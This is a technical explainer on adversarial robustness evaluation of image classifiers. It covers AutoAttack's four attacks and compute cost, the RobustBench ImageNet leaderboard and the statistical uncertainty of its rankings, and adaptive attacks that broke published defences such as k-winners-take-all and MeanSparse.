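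The squares get smaller as the search goes on. With AutoAttack's settings, the first squares cover 80% of the image, and the attack halves that share six times during its 5,000 tries. For a 224 × 224 image, the sides shrink from about 200 pixels to about 25.

The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose filters also process small square patches. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of changed pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square fully contains the largest number of filter positions. In their test on a normally trained ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), square changes needed 73 tries on average to fool the network, compared with 339 for changes to the same number of randomly scattered pixels.

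Square Attack never computes a gradient, so a defence cannot stop it just by making gradients useless. On the handwritten-digit network trained with logit squeezing, a single run with up to 20,000 tries reduced accuracy to 2.6%, below the 5.0% that Mosbach and colleagues had reached with many restarts of PGD. It is much weaker when gradients are informative. On the adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50, it reduced accuracy to 46.8%, compared with 27.7% for targeted APGD.

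### What each attack catches

Croce and Hein's results for individual networks show why they combined the attacks. This table gives accuracies in per cent, so the lowest figure in a row marks the strongest attack.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new loss function | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
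| CIFAR-10, bilateral adversarial training | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 |

K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest signals in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals are kept, so the network's scores change abruptly and its gradients are unreliable for finding adversarial examples. Targeted FAB found no adversarial examples for this network, while Square Attack found the most. Against a network trained with bilateral adversarial training, FAB was the strongest single attack, but all four attacks together lowered accuracy by about two percentage points more because they succeeded on different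 images.

APGD on cross-entropy is rarely the strongest attack on these networks, but it takes little compute, and Croce and Hein found that it worked best against randomised defences. The output of a randomised defence may vary from one run to the next, so a successful attack has to make the correct class much less probable.

### The standard sequence

The standard version of AutoAttack runs the attacks in a fixed order:

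1. APGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 iterations.
2. Targeted APGD on the DLR loss, with 100 iterations for each of nine target classes.
3. Targeted FAB, with 100 iterations for each of nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 tries.

Images that the network misclassifies before any attack count as errors from the start. Each attack then runs only on the images that have survived so far. Suppose there are ten test images, and the network gets images 1 and 2 wrong without any changes. On its own, APGD on cross-entropy would succeed on images 3, 4 and 5. Targeted APGD and targeted FAB would each succeed on 3, 4 and 6, and Square Attack on 3 and 7. The sequence goes as follows:

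| Stage | Images tested | New errors | Images left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1–10 | 1, 2 | 3–10 | 80% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 3–10 | 3, 4, 5 | 6–10 | 50% |
| Targeted APGD | 6–10 | 6 | 7–10 | 40% |
| Targeted FAB | 7–10 | none | 7–10 | 40% |
| Square Attack | 7–10 | 7 | 8–10 | 30% |

Each attack alone would have left robust accuracy at 50% or higher, but together they reduce it to 30%. AutoAttack takes the worst result for each image and then averages over the images, as the definition of robust accuracy requires. Apart from random variation between runs, the order of the attacks affects only the amount of compute used. It makes sense to start with the attack that needs the least compute, because later attacks can skip the images it breaks.

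The "new errors" column is also a poor measure of how strong the later attacks are. Targeted FAB finds no new errors in this example, although it would have done as well as either version of APGD if it had run first.

### What a run costs

Most of AutoAttack's computation is passes through the network. A forward pass computes the scores, and a backward pass computes a gradient. APGD needs one of each per iteration, FAB needs two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, and Square Attack needs one forward pass per try. If every attack fails on an image, that image takes about 9,700 passes in total.

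The total depends on how many images survive each stage. The following estimate for 5,000 ImageNet photographs uses the survival rates of the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which had 63.4% clean accuracy:

| Attack | Passes per image | Images attacked | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 200 | 3,170 | 0.6 million |
| Targeted APGD | 1,800 | 1,550 | 2.8 million |
| Targeted FAB | 2,700 | about 1,385 | 3.7 million |
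| Square Attack | 5,000 | about 1,385 | 6.9 million |
| All four | 9,700 | | 14.1 million |

About 11.1 million of these are forward passes and 3.0 million are backward passes. Measuring clean accuracy takes only 5,000 forward passes. More robust networks take more computation to test because more images reach the attacks that need the most computation. For a normally trained ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy, the whole evaluation would take under 0.8 million passes if the first attack succeeded on every image.

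Melis, Scionis and colleagues counted passes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in *Less is more*, and their results support this method of estimation. One robust network still classified 71.4% of the images correctly after APGD on cross-entropy and 67.8% after targeted APGD. The same arithmetic gives about 6,700 passes per image, close to the measured 6,683.

They also questioned whether the full sequence is worth running. On three robust networks, targeted FAB and Square Attack used more than three quarters of the passes under l-infinity attacks, but found adversarial examples for at most two more images out of 1,000. On a k-winners-take-all network, however, Square Attack lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. Melis, Scionis and colleagues recommend using only the two APGD attacks on ordinary robust networks, and running the full sequence only when gradient masking is suspected. That would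 save a lot of time, but it depends on the evaluator suspecting a problem, and many early defences failed because their designers had not. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, also criticised the amount of computation AutoAttack needs, and reported that a rival attack lowered robust accuracy further with about a tenth of the iterations.

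### Nine targets out of 999

Targeted APGD and targeted FAB aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of the 999 on ImageNet.

AutoAttack counts any wrong label as a success, so an attack aimed at one terrier breed still succeeds if the model outputs "sofa". APGD on cross-entropy and Square Attack have no target, so they can also end up at any of the 999 wrong classes. But the strongest attack in the suite targets only nine classes, and it may miss adversarial examples in the direction of the other 990.

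High-scoring classes are sensible targets, but they are not always the easiest to reach. Suppose the second-placed class trails the correct one by 2 and the absolute slopes add up to 100. FAB's distance formula then puts its boundary at an estimated 5.1/255. If the thirtieth-placed class trails by 6 but its slopes add up to 450, its boundary is at an estimated 3.4/255. Of the two, only the thirtieth-placed class would be within reach at a budget of 4/255, and neither targeted attack would try it.

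Leaving out target classes can only make a network look more robust than it is. Trying all 999 incorrect classes with targeted APGD would take about 200,000 passes per surviving image, 111 times the present number. For the ResNet-50 in the compute estimate, this attack alone would take roughly 310 million passes.

### The "plus" and "rand" versions

The software also includes a version called "plus", which needs more computation. Croce and Hein list six attacks in it: the two targeted attacks, Square Attack, and untargeted versions of FAB and of APGD on each of the two losses. The untargeted versions each have five restarts. "Plus" is poorly suited to ImageNet because untargeted FAB needs the gradient of every class score. The standard version switched to targeted attacks in August 2020, partly to handle datasets with many classes.

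The "rand" version is for defences with a random component, such as random resizing. It runs only untargeted APGD, once on cross-entropy and once on the DLR loss, and averages 20 gradients at every step to reduce noise. This takes up to 8,000 passes per image. FAB is unsuitable because it stops on or very near the decision boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct label. Since September 2021, the software has printed warnings when the standard version may be the wrong choice.

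### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them presented at leading conferences. For 49 deterministic models, they compared its results with the robust accuracy that each model's designers had reported. AutoAttack gave a lower figure for 48 of them. The median drop was 3.9 percentage points, but 13 models dropped by more than 10 points, including 8 that dropped by more than 30.

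The one exception was a CIFAR-10 network from Qin and colleagues. They had reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%, and AutoAttack measured 52.84%. Their own test was unusually thorough, with 180 restarts of a PGD variant and 200 iterations per restart.

Croce and Hein also made nine comparisons for randomised defences, using a modified set of attacks. Accuracy fell in all nine, by more than 10 points in seven and by more than 25 in three.

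Targeted APGD was the most reliable single attack. It found a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for 45 of the 49 deterministic models, compared with 39 for targeted FAB, 21 for APGD on cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. It was within 12 points of the best attack on every model, while each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on some model.

The new figures changed the order of the defences as well as their scores. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, one trained with a method called adversarial interpolation had the highest reported robust accuracy, at 68.7%. AutoAttack reduced this to 36.45%, which put the network in 17th place. An adversarially trained network from a 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues came tenth with 44.04%, ahead of several later defences whose designers had claimed much better results.

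Some of the differences between reported and measured figures may have causes other than the attack. A few designers had used only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain some networks because the originals were unavailable. These problems are unlikely to explain drops of 30 points or more.

There was much less evidence for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. Only two of the 49 models were ImageNet networks, and only one of those was evaluated against l-infinity attacks. Croce and Hein tested this model, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, on 1,000 images, and its robust accuracy fell from a reported 33.38% to 27.6%. Targeted APGD alone reduced it to 27.7%, so the other three attacks together fooled the model on only one more image. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

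## How is the RobustBench ImageNet leaderboard built, and how precise are its ranks?

A ranking based on AutoAttack is informative only if the attacks work about equally well on every model, so Croce and colleagues limit which models can enter RobustBench.

### Entry rules

Three rules exclude designs that often make attacks fail without making the model more robust.

A model's gradients must not be zero almost everywhere. Thermometer encoding, for example, breaks this rule. An attacker can use gradient-free attacks on such a defence, but they are generally weaker than gradient-based ones. An attacker can also use a substitute gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did against image cleaning, but the substitute has to suit the particular defence, so it is hard to include in a fixed test. Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defence that relied only on zero gradients, so the rule probably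 excludes little of value.

A model must also give the same output every time it receives the same image. Randomness adds noise to an attacker's estimate of the gradient, which weakens both white-box and black-box attacks. Averaging over many random draws often, but not always, solves this problem. Randomness also makes robust accuracy harder to define. If a network labels an altered image correctly in seven runs out of ten, it is unclear whether the network should count as robust on that image.

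Finally, a model must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image. Defense-GAN, for example, searches the images a generative network can produce for the one closest to the input, then classifies that image. A gradient-based attack would have to trace each pixel's effect through every step of the search, which is very difficult or takes an extreme amount of computation. Testers usually need to design special losses for these defences by hand.

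The rules also exclude some defences that work, such as randomized smoothing, which comes with a proof of robustness but relies on random noise. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules could discourage some kinds of research and plan to relax them if reliable standard tests become available.

Some models satisfy all three rules and still mask their gradients. AutoAttack measured 18.50% accuracy on the k-winners-take-all network, but Croce and colleagues lowered this to 7.40% by restarting Square Attack 30 times. Square Attack had already succeeded on many images where the gradient-based attacks failed, so AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than a further 0.2 percentage points (ten images out of 5,000). The leaderboard marks such entries as potentially unreliable.

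### From submission to entry

A new entry needs a public paper describing the method. Its developers must also share the model's weights, at least with RobustBench's maintainers.

A model's developers specify how to prepare photographs for it. They commonly resize each photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, crop the central 224 × 224 pixels and scale the values to between 0 and 1. RobustBench then allows the attack to change each value of the prepared image by up to 4/255, whatever the input size. In a 384 × 384 image, the attacker can change 442,368 values, almost three times as many as in a 224 × 224 image. Croce and colleagues accept that this makes the attacker's task not fully comparable between models, but they treat input size as a design choice, like the architecture.

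RobustBench evaluates each model on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which researchers usually treat as the test set. Attacking all 50,000 would take too much computation. Croce and colleagues drew the 5,000 at random once and published the photographs' identifiers, so that every model is evaluated on the same ones. Evaluating a ResNet-18, the smallest network on the ImageNet list, took 1.6 hours on a single V100 graphics processor.

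The software then writes a record containing the clean accuracy and the AutoAttack accuracy. The developers add the other fields by hand:

- the paper's title, authors, link and venue
- the architecture and the number of forward passes
- the dataset and the budget
- whether the model used additional training data
- the robust accuracy that the paper reported.

The last field makes overestimates easy to spot. Croce and colleagues' example record lists a CIFAR-10 network with a reported robust accuracy of 58% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.42%. The maintainers also run AutoAttack independently of the developers.

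Developers who make their model's weights public can have the model added to the Model Zoo, a library from which anyone can load it with a few lines of code. Those who want to keep the weights private can email them to the maintainers, who then add the model only to the leaderboard. The maintainers may also list a model temporarily without its weights if the developers have run AutoAttack on it. They mark such entries as unverified and can remove them if the weights never arrive.

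Anyone who finds a lower robust accuracy for a model than AutoAttack did can submit it through the "New external evaluation(s)" form in the project's code repository. The website shows the AutoAttack figure and the best known figure, which is the lowest from any accepted evaluation, in separate columns. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used the AutoAttack figures and named MeanSparse Swin-L the most robust model on ImageNet, with 62.12%, but its best known figure is 58.92%, which puts it third. A model keeps its AutoAttack figure if nobody has tried a stronger attack on it, so the ranking compares models that have faced different amounts of testing.

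### The ImageNet table

The project's package page lists 29 models that aim to be robust, plus an ordinary ResNet-50 for comparison. Many of the 29 use transformer designs such as Swin, ViT and XCiT, which split an image into patches and learn how much weight to give the other patches when processing each one. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional design that borrows some features from transformers. The letters L, B, S and T after these names mean large, base, small and tiny, and "ConvStem" means the network begins with a short stack of convolutional layers. The robustness project ARES released several of the models.

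The years below come from RobustBench's model names. The last column converts each robust accuracy into a number of images out of 5,000.

| Rank | Model | Type | Year | Clean | Robust | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIMIR Swin-L | transformer | 2024 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 2,984 |
| 2 | ARES Swin-L | transformer | 2023 | 78.92% | 59.56% | 2,978 |
| 3 | MeanSparse Swin-L | transformer | 2024 | 78.80% | 58.92% | 2,946 |
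| 4 | MixedNUTS (ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L) | both | 2024 | 81.48% | 58.50% | 2,925 |
| 5 | ARES ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 2023 | 78.02% | 58.48% | 2,924 |
| 6 | MeanSparse ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 2024 | 77.92% | 58.22% | 2,911 |
| 7 | ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | convolutional | 2023 | 77.00% | 57.70% | 2,885 |
| 8 | ARES Swin-B | transformer | 2023 | 76.16% | 56.16% | 2,808 |
| 9 | ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | convolutional | 2023 | 75.90% | 56.14% | 2,807 |
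| 10 | MIMIR Swin-B | transformer | 2024 | 76.62% | 55.90% | 2,795 |
| 11 | ARES ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 2023 | 76.02% | 55.82% | 2,791 |
| 12 | ViT-B + ConvStem | transformer | 2023 | 76.30% | 54.66% | 2,733 |
| 13 | Swin-L (natural input gradients) | transformer | 2024 | 79.36% | 53.82% | 2,691 |
| 14 | ConvNeXt-S + ConvStem | convolutional | 2023 | 74.10% | 52.42% | 2,621 |
| 15 | Swin-B (natural input gradients) | transformer | 2024 | 77.76% | 51.56% | 2,578 |
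| 16 | ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | convolutional | 2023 | 72.72% | 49.46% | 2,473 |
| 17 | RaWideResNet-101-2 | convolutional | 2023 | 73.44% | 48.94% | 2,447 |
| 18 | ViT-S + ConvStem | transformer | 2023 | 72.56% | 48.08% | 2,404 |
| 19 | XCiT-L12 | transformer | 2022 | 73.76% | 47.60% | 2,380 |
| 20 | XCiT-M12 | transformer | 2022 | 74.04% | 45.24% | 2,262 |
| 21 | XCiT-S12 | transformer | 2022 | 72.34% | 41.78% | 2,089 |
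| 22 | WideResNet-50-2 (data filtering) | convolutional | 2024 | 68.76% | 40.60% | 2,030 |
| 23 | Swin-B | transformer | 2022 | 74.66% | 38.30% | 1,915 |
| 24 | WideResNet-50-2 | convolutional | 2020 | 68.46% | 38.14% | 1,907 |
| 25 | ResNet-50 | convolutional | 2020 | 64.02% | 34.96% | 1,748 |
| 26 | ViT-B | transformer | 2022 | 68.38% | 34.40% | 1,720 |
| 27 | ResNet-50 | convolutional | 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% | 1,461 |
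| 28 | ResNet-50 (fast training) | convolutional | 2020 | 55.62% | 26.24% | 1,312 |
| 29 | ResNet-18 | convolutional | 2020 | 52.92% | 25.32% | 1,266 |
| 30 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | convolutional | – | 76.52% | 0.00% | 0 |

Robust accuracy ranges from 25.32% to 59.68% among the 29 robust models, a difference of 1,718 images. The top scores are clustered. The first seven models are large and lie within two percentage points of each other. The next four are base-sized, with roughly half as many parameters, and the highest and lowest of them differ by only 17 images.

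The models ranked third, fourth and sixth build on the weights of the two ARES models ranked second and fifth, so the top six places contain fewer than six independent results.

The table appears to date from spring 2025. PyPI's *recent updates for robustbench* (2025), a feed from the public index of Python packages, dates the release of the version containing it to 11 April 2025. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, recorded no changes to the project's main repository between 31 March and the end of August that year.

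The ImageNet entries do not seem to have changed by July 2026 either. Bunzel counted 30 models then, with a mean clean accuracy of 73.12%, and found that the newest model anywhere in RobustBench dated from 2024. The 30 rows above have the same mean. Without the ordinary ResNet-50 the mean would differ, so Bunzel evidently counted it as a robust model.

RobustBench does not list every published model, and at least one unlisted model has a higher reported score than the leader. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, followed RobustBench's procedure with 5,000 validation images and measured 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255 for a transformer with about a billion parameters. That is 11.3 points above the listed leader's score.

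### Sampling error

The 5,000 test photographs are a sample, and a different sample would give slightly different scores. For a model with robust accuracy p on n images, the standard error is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a score of 60% on 5,000 images, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0069, or about 0.7 percentage points (35 images). A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so the leader's runs from roughly 58.3% to 61.0%. The top five models all score within that range.

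The first and second models differ by 0.12 points, or six images. That gap is about a sixth of one model's standard error, so the table gives almost no evidence about which would do better on new photographs. Fourth and fifth place differ by a single image, as do eighth and ninth.

This calculation covers only the chance involved in which images were sampled. AutoAttack may also have missed adversarial examples, which could affect one model much more than another. The leader also has the highest of several close scores, and choosing a model this way tends to favor one that was lucky with the sample.

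### Paired comparisons

Comparing two models' error bars ignores that both models were tested on the same images. If the sample contains many easy images, both scores rise and the gap between them may hardly change. A paired test removes this shared variation by using only the images on which the models' results differ.

Let b be the number of images that only model A gets right under attack, and c the number that only model B gets right. Images that both get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the gap. Then

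gap = (b − c) / n

standard error of the gap ≈ √(b + c) / n

where the second formula assumes that the models are about equally robust. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for results of this kind, asks how likely such an uneven split between b and c would be if each of the b + c images were a fair coin toss.

Pairing helps more when the two models' results differ on fewer images. If their results were unrelated, two models with 60% robust accuracy each would differ on about 2,400 of the 5,000 images. In practice they should differ on far fewer, because images that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

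| Images on which the results differ | Standard error of the gap | Smallest gap significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 (unrelated results) | 0.98 points | 1.92 points (96 images) |
| 1,000 | 0.63 points | 1.24 points (62 images) |
| 500 | 0.45 points | 0.88 points (44 images) |
| 250 | 0.32 points | 0.62 points (31 images) |

The first- and fourth-place models, for example, are 59 images apart. Their confidence intervals overlap, and a test that treated their results as independent would not distinguish the gap from chance. A paired test would give strong evidence that the first is more robust to AutoAttack if the models' results differ on 500 images, but the evidence would fall just short of the usual significance threshold if they differ on 1,000.

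Even a paired test is unlikely to separate first from second. With a gap of six images, McNemar's exact test gives a significant result only if the models differ on exactly six of the 5,000 images and the leader gets all six right (p = 0.03). With a seven-to-one split, p rises to 0.07. Two separately trained networks will almost certainly differ on more than six images.

Of the 28 gaps between neighbours in the ranking of 29 robust models, only seven would be significant if the models' results were unrelated. If every pair of neighbours differed on 500 images, 12 would be significant, which is still fewer than half.

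RobustBench records only totals, so its table doesn't contain enough data for a paired test. But the Model Zoo weights and the image identifiers are public, so anyone with enough computing power can rerun AutoAttack and save the result for each image. A paired test is most useful for closely related models, such as a model and a modified version of it, because their results may differ on very few images. The comparison is fair only if the attacks on both models are equally strong.

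### Results on another sample

A separate sample of 1,000 validation images provides a check on these calculations. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares robust models' judgements with people's. To describe the models, it reports AutoAttack results on this sample at 4/255, including results for 19 models that are also in the RobustBench table.

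The top two models change places on this sample of 1,000 images. ARES Swin-L, second on RobustBench, has 62.3% robust accuracy, and MIMIR Swin-L, which is first there, has 61.4%. The gap is only nine images, and each model's standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the new order is no more reliable than the old one.

| Model | RobustBench, 5,000 images | Reznik and colleagues, 1,000 images | Difference |
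|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIR Swin-L | 59.68% | 61.4% | +1.7 points |
| ARES Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.3% | +2.7 points |
| ARES ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | 60.1% | +1.6 points |
| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 57.70% | 60.5% | +2.8 points |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 56.14% | 58.5% | +2.4 points |
| MIMIR Swin-B | 55.90% | 57.7% | +1.8 points |

All 19 models score higher on the smaller sample of 1,000 images, by 0.5 to 2.8 points (1.6 on average). Their clean accuracies are also higher, which suggests that these images are somewhat easier, though differences in image preparation could have the same effect. A score of 62.3% on this sample therefore does not belong in the RobustBench table, where it would wrongly rank first.

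If each model's results were unrelated to the others', the 19 differences would typically vary by about 1.7 points around their average, but they vary by only about 0.6. The choice of photographs moves all the scores up or down together, so a paired test can detect smaller gaps than error bars suggest.

The overall order is much more stable than the top two places. The 19 models form 171 pairs, and only four pairs change order between the two samples. In all four, the models are less than 0.8 points apart on RobustBench. Another pair, 1.3 points apart on RobustBench, is tied on the smaller sample. This suggests that gaps of two points or more are unlikely to come from the choice of photographs, while gaps below about one point may well do so. Both samples used AutoAttack, so their agreement does not rule out errors from the attack itself.

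### Reruns and software versions

AutoAttack's random choices add very little uncertainty. When Croce and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test of a ResNet-18 with four random seeds, robust accuracy averaged 25.31%, with a standard deviation of 0.010 points, or half an image out of 5,000. They did not report this test for a large ImageNet model. If the variation is similarly small for the top models, rerunning the attack on the same 5,000 photographs would probably keep the leader in first place, but a new set of photographs could easily put another model first.

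Software can have a larger effect. Croce and colleagues found that using different versions of PyTorch and torchvision, the libraries that run the networks and prepare the images, changed one model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points, or eight of the 5,000 images. The gap between first and second place is six images. The researchers suspected that the versions resize images slightly differently, and they specified which versions to use so that others could reproduce the results. The package page still warns of small fluctuations between versions.

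Croce and colleagues did not expect these shifts to affect the overall ranking. That was reasonable in 2021, when the ImageNet leaderboard for l-infinity attacks had only six entries, but five pairs of neighbours in the current table are within eight images of each other. If a new software version changed robust accuracy as much as it changed clean accuracy, and affected one model more than its neighbour, any of those pairs could swap places even if the models and the attack stayed the same.

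## When does AutoAttack overstate robustness, and what do adaptive attacks add?

Running AutoAttack again on the same model gives almost the same score, but that score is too high if all four attacks miss the same adversarial examples each time. To write an adaptive attack, the attacker works out which part of a defence blocks the standard attacks and changes the attack to get past it. The largest corrections on RobustBench have been to the scores of models that add an unusual component to a network.

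### Thirteen broken defences

Almost no papers on new defences included adaptive tests in 2017. About a third did by 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. That year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues checked how good these tests were in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They chose thirteen defences that illustrated different ideas, all from three leading machine-learning conferences, and built new attacks on each. Every attack reduced robustness below the claimed level. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams confirmed the results, and the other did not reply.

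The table lists five of the results, all on CIFAR-10. The budgets differ between rows, so the defences are not comparable with one another.

| Defence | Earlier accuracy | After the new attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | estimates a smoothed gradient from many tiny changes to the image |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | longer steps, more steps and repeated runs |
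| Error-correcting codes | 57% | 5% | removes functions that weaken the gradient, and tries several wrong classes |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% | aims at one wrong class and its detector at a time |
| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | 57% | 43.9% | averages the gradient over the defence's random choices |

Adversarial training explains nearly all of the 43.9% robust accuracy in the last row, because the baseline model already had 42.5% without mixup inference.

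Only one of the thirteen attacks came with an ImageNet result. It targeted a defence that rejected any image failing either of two tests. To pass, an image had to keep its label when random noise was added, and it had to lie fairly close to a decision boundary, so that an attack could easily change its label. The designers assumed that no adversarial example would pass both tests. Tramèr and colleagues first made an adversarial example that the network classified with high confidence, then searched along the line between it and the original photograph for a point that passed both. Accuracy fell below 1% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the defence detected none of the altered images.

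### Building an attack for one defence

Tramèr and colleagues read each defense's paper and code, wrote down why the original attack might have failed, and tested that hypothesis with the simplest attack they could, usually gradient descent with a new loss. They added components only when the simple version failed, and their final attacks were simpler than the ones the defense designers had used.

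Simplifying an attack often meant finding out which parts of a defence mattered. One defence built on generative networks computed four loss terms for each class, combined them into a score, and rejected images with unusual scores. Its designers attacked all of these parts together and found no adversarial examples, even with large changes to the images. However, only one of the four terms had much influence on the class scores. An attack on that term, modified to also get past the rejection step, reduced accuracy to 1%.

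**Replacing a gradient.** Some components have no useful slope. Earlier, Athalye and colleagues got past image cleaning by computing the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. Their general method is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA, and it works on any layer of a network. If layer h blocks the gradient, the attacker picks a smooth function g that behaves roughly like h, and then computes

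forward pass: the real layer, h(v)

backward pass: the slope of g at v, in place of the slope of h

For a layer that rounds 0.64 to 0.6, g can be g(v) = v, which has a slope of 1 everywhere. The attack still uses the defence's real output at every step. Only the gradient is approximate, so the attack often needs more iterations. Athalye and colleagues also tried using g on both the forward and backward passes. This failed completely on one defence and was many times less effective on another.

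A related trick replaces a vote with an average. One of the thirteen defences ran three networks at different numerical precisions and returned the majority's answer. The vote can change only when a network changes its prediction, so it gives the attacker no gradient to follow. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The original evaluation had reported 13.5% accuracy at 0.1, a budget about three times as large.

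Mixup inference blends the input with other, randomly chosen images and averages the network's predictions. Its designers wrote an adaptive attack, but it only averaged the finished adversarial examples from several ordinary attacks. A later attack averaged gradients over many random blends at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT).

Averaging also helped against k-winners-take-all, a deterministic defense whose output changes so abruptly that it seems random. Tramèr and colleagues estimated each gradient from 20,000 small changes to the image and took 100 PGD steps. This requires at least two million forward passes per image, about 200 times as many as a full AutoAttack run.

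An adaptive attack can change the loss, which should rise only when the attack is getting closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss consistent, and found that many designers had used inconsistent losses. Even the image that maximises an inconsistent loss may fail to fool the defence.

In asymmetrical adversarial training, for example, a classifier first picks a class, and a detector trained for that class then accepts or rejects the image. The designers' attack tried to fool the classifier and all ten detectors. But if the classifier picks "dog", only the dog detector affects the result, so fooling the cat detector doesn't help. A better attack targets each wrong class in turn, raising both the classifier's score for that class and the score of that class's detector, and keeps the best result.

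Detectors that look for unusual scores need another kind of loss. One defence compared a network's scores on an image with its scores on a noisy copy, because adversarial examples tend to react to noise differently from ordinary images. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image x* from another class and minimised

‖ z(x′) − z(x*) ‖²

where z(x) stands for all the class scores of image x. The altered image then has nearly the same scores as a genuine one, which leaves the detector little to detect. This reduced accuracy to 17% at 8/255, and averaging over the noise reduced it to 0%.

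Breaking the ensemble trained for diversity took a more thorough search but no new loss. The original evaluation used several similar attacks with 10 steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, so a pixel could reach the edge of its allowed range only if every step moved it in the same direction. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and running the attack three times per image lowered it to 7%. An attack that was unavailable when the defense was published broke the remaining images.

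Attacks can also be too weak during training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, although several designers had claimed that adding it made their defence stronger. If a defence keeps the training attack from finding adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them.

### Can a fixed set of attacks be enough?

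Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Their informal theorem is that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. The same holds for a set of four attacks such as AutoAttack, and for an adaptive attack copied from an earlier paper. Tramèr and colleagues therefore regard tests with existing attacks as a sanity check.

AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences. On two of them, it succeeded only partly, while the new attacks succeeded completely. It also cannot be applied directly to defences that detect and reject images, because it is designed for classifiers that label every image.

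Croce and colleagues accept that adaptive attacks are necessary for defences in general, but argue that a leaderboard can remove most of the need for them by restricting which defences may enter. Adaptive attacks also take a lot of time, and no two testers will run the same ones, so the results are hard to rank.

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard provides some evidence on this disagreement, because it shows the AutoAttack figure beside the best known one. Leaving out the ordinary network at the bottom, RobustBench lists 98 models. For 16 of them, another evaluation gave a lower figure:

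- Eleven fell by 0.13 percentage points or less. All eleven had an extra test with MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at several wrong classes in turn.
- One, MixedNUTS, fell by 0.37 points.
- Four fell by more than two points: two versions of MeanSparse, a network with a neural-ODE block (a layer defined by a differential equation), and k-winners-take-all.

This gives Croce and colleagues limited support for plain adversarially trained networks, because MultiTargeted works much like AutoAttack's own targeted APGD and could miss the same examples. The other 82 models have the same figure in both columns, which could mean that nobody submitted a stronger attack. The four large drops support Tramèr and colleagues, since all four models got onto the leaderboard despite its restrictions, and three of them had AutoAttack figures among the top five.

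### MeanSparse

MeanSparse is an add-on for a network that has already had adversarial training. Its designers reasoned that small variations of an internal signal around its average contribute little to clean accuracy, but give an attacker room to work. They added an operator at the network's activation functions that removes these variations. For a signal v with average μ and a threshold T,

MeanSparse(v) = μ if |v − μ| ≤ T

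MeanSparse(v) = v otherwise

T is a multiple of the signal's standard deviation. If μ is 0.5 and T is 0.2, signals of 0.45 and 0.65 both become 0.5, while 0.8 stays 0.8.

Inside the band from 0.3 to 0.7, the output is always 0.5, so its slope is zero. Backpropagation multiplies slopes layer by layer, so a zero slope blocks the gradient through that signal. Outside the band the slope is 1, and the gradient passes through unchanged. The attacker therefore still gets a gradient, but it leaves out every signal that is near its average. It also doesn't reflect the jump in output from 0.5 to just over 0.7 when a signal rises above the band. RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, but a partly blocked gradient doesn't break that rule.

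The designers first reported a small gain in robust accuracy on ImageNet, from 59.56% for the unmodified ARES Swin-L to 59.64%. They later reported 62.12%, a gain of 128 images out of 5,000 over the unmodified network. The best known figure is now 58.92%, 32 images below the unmodified network.

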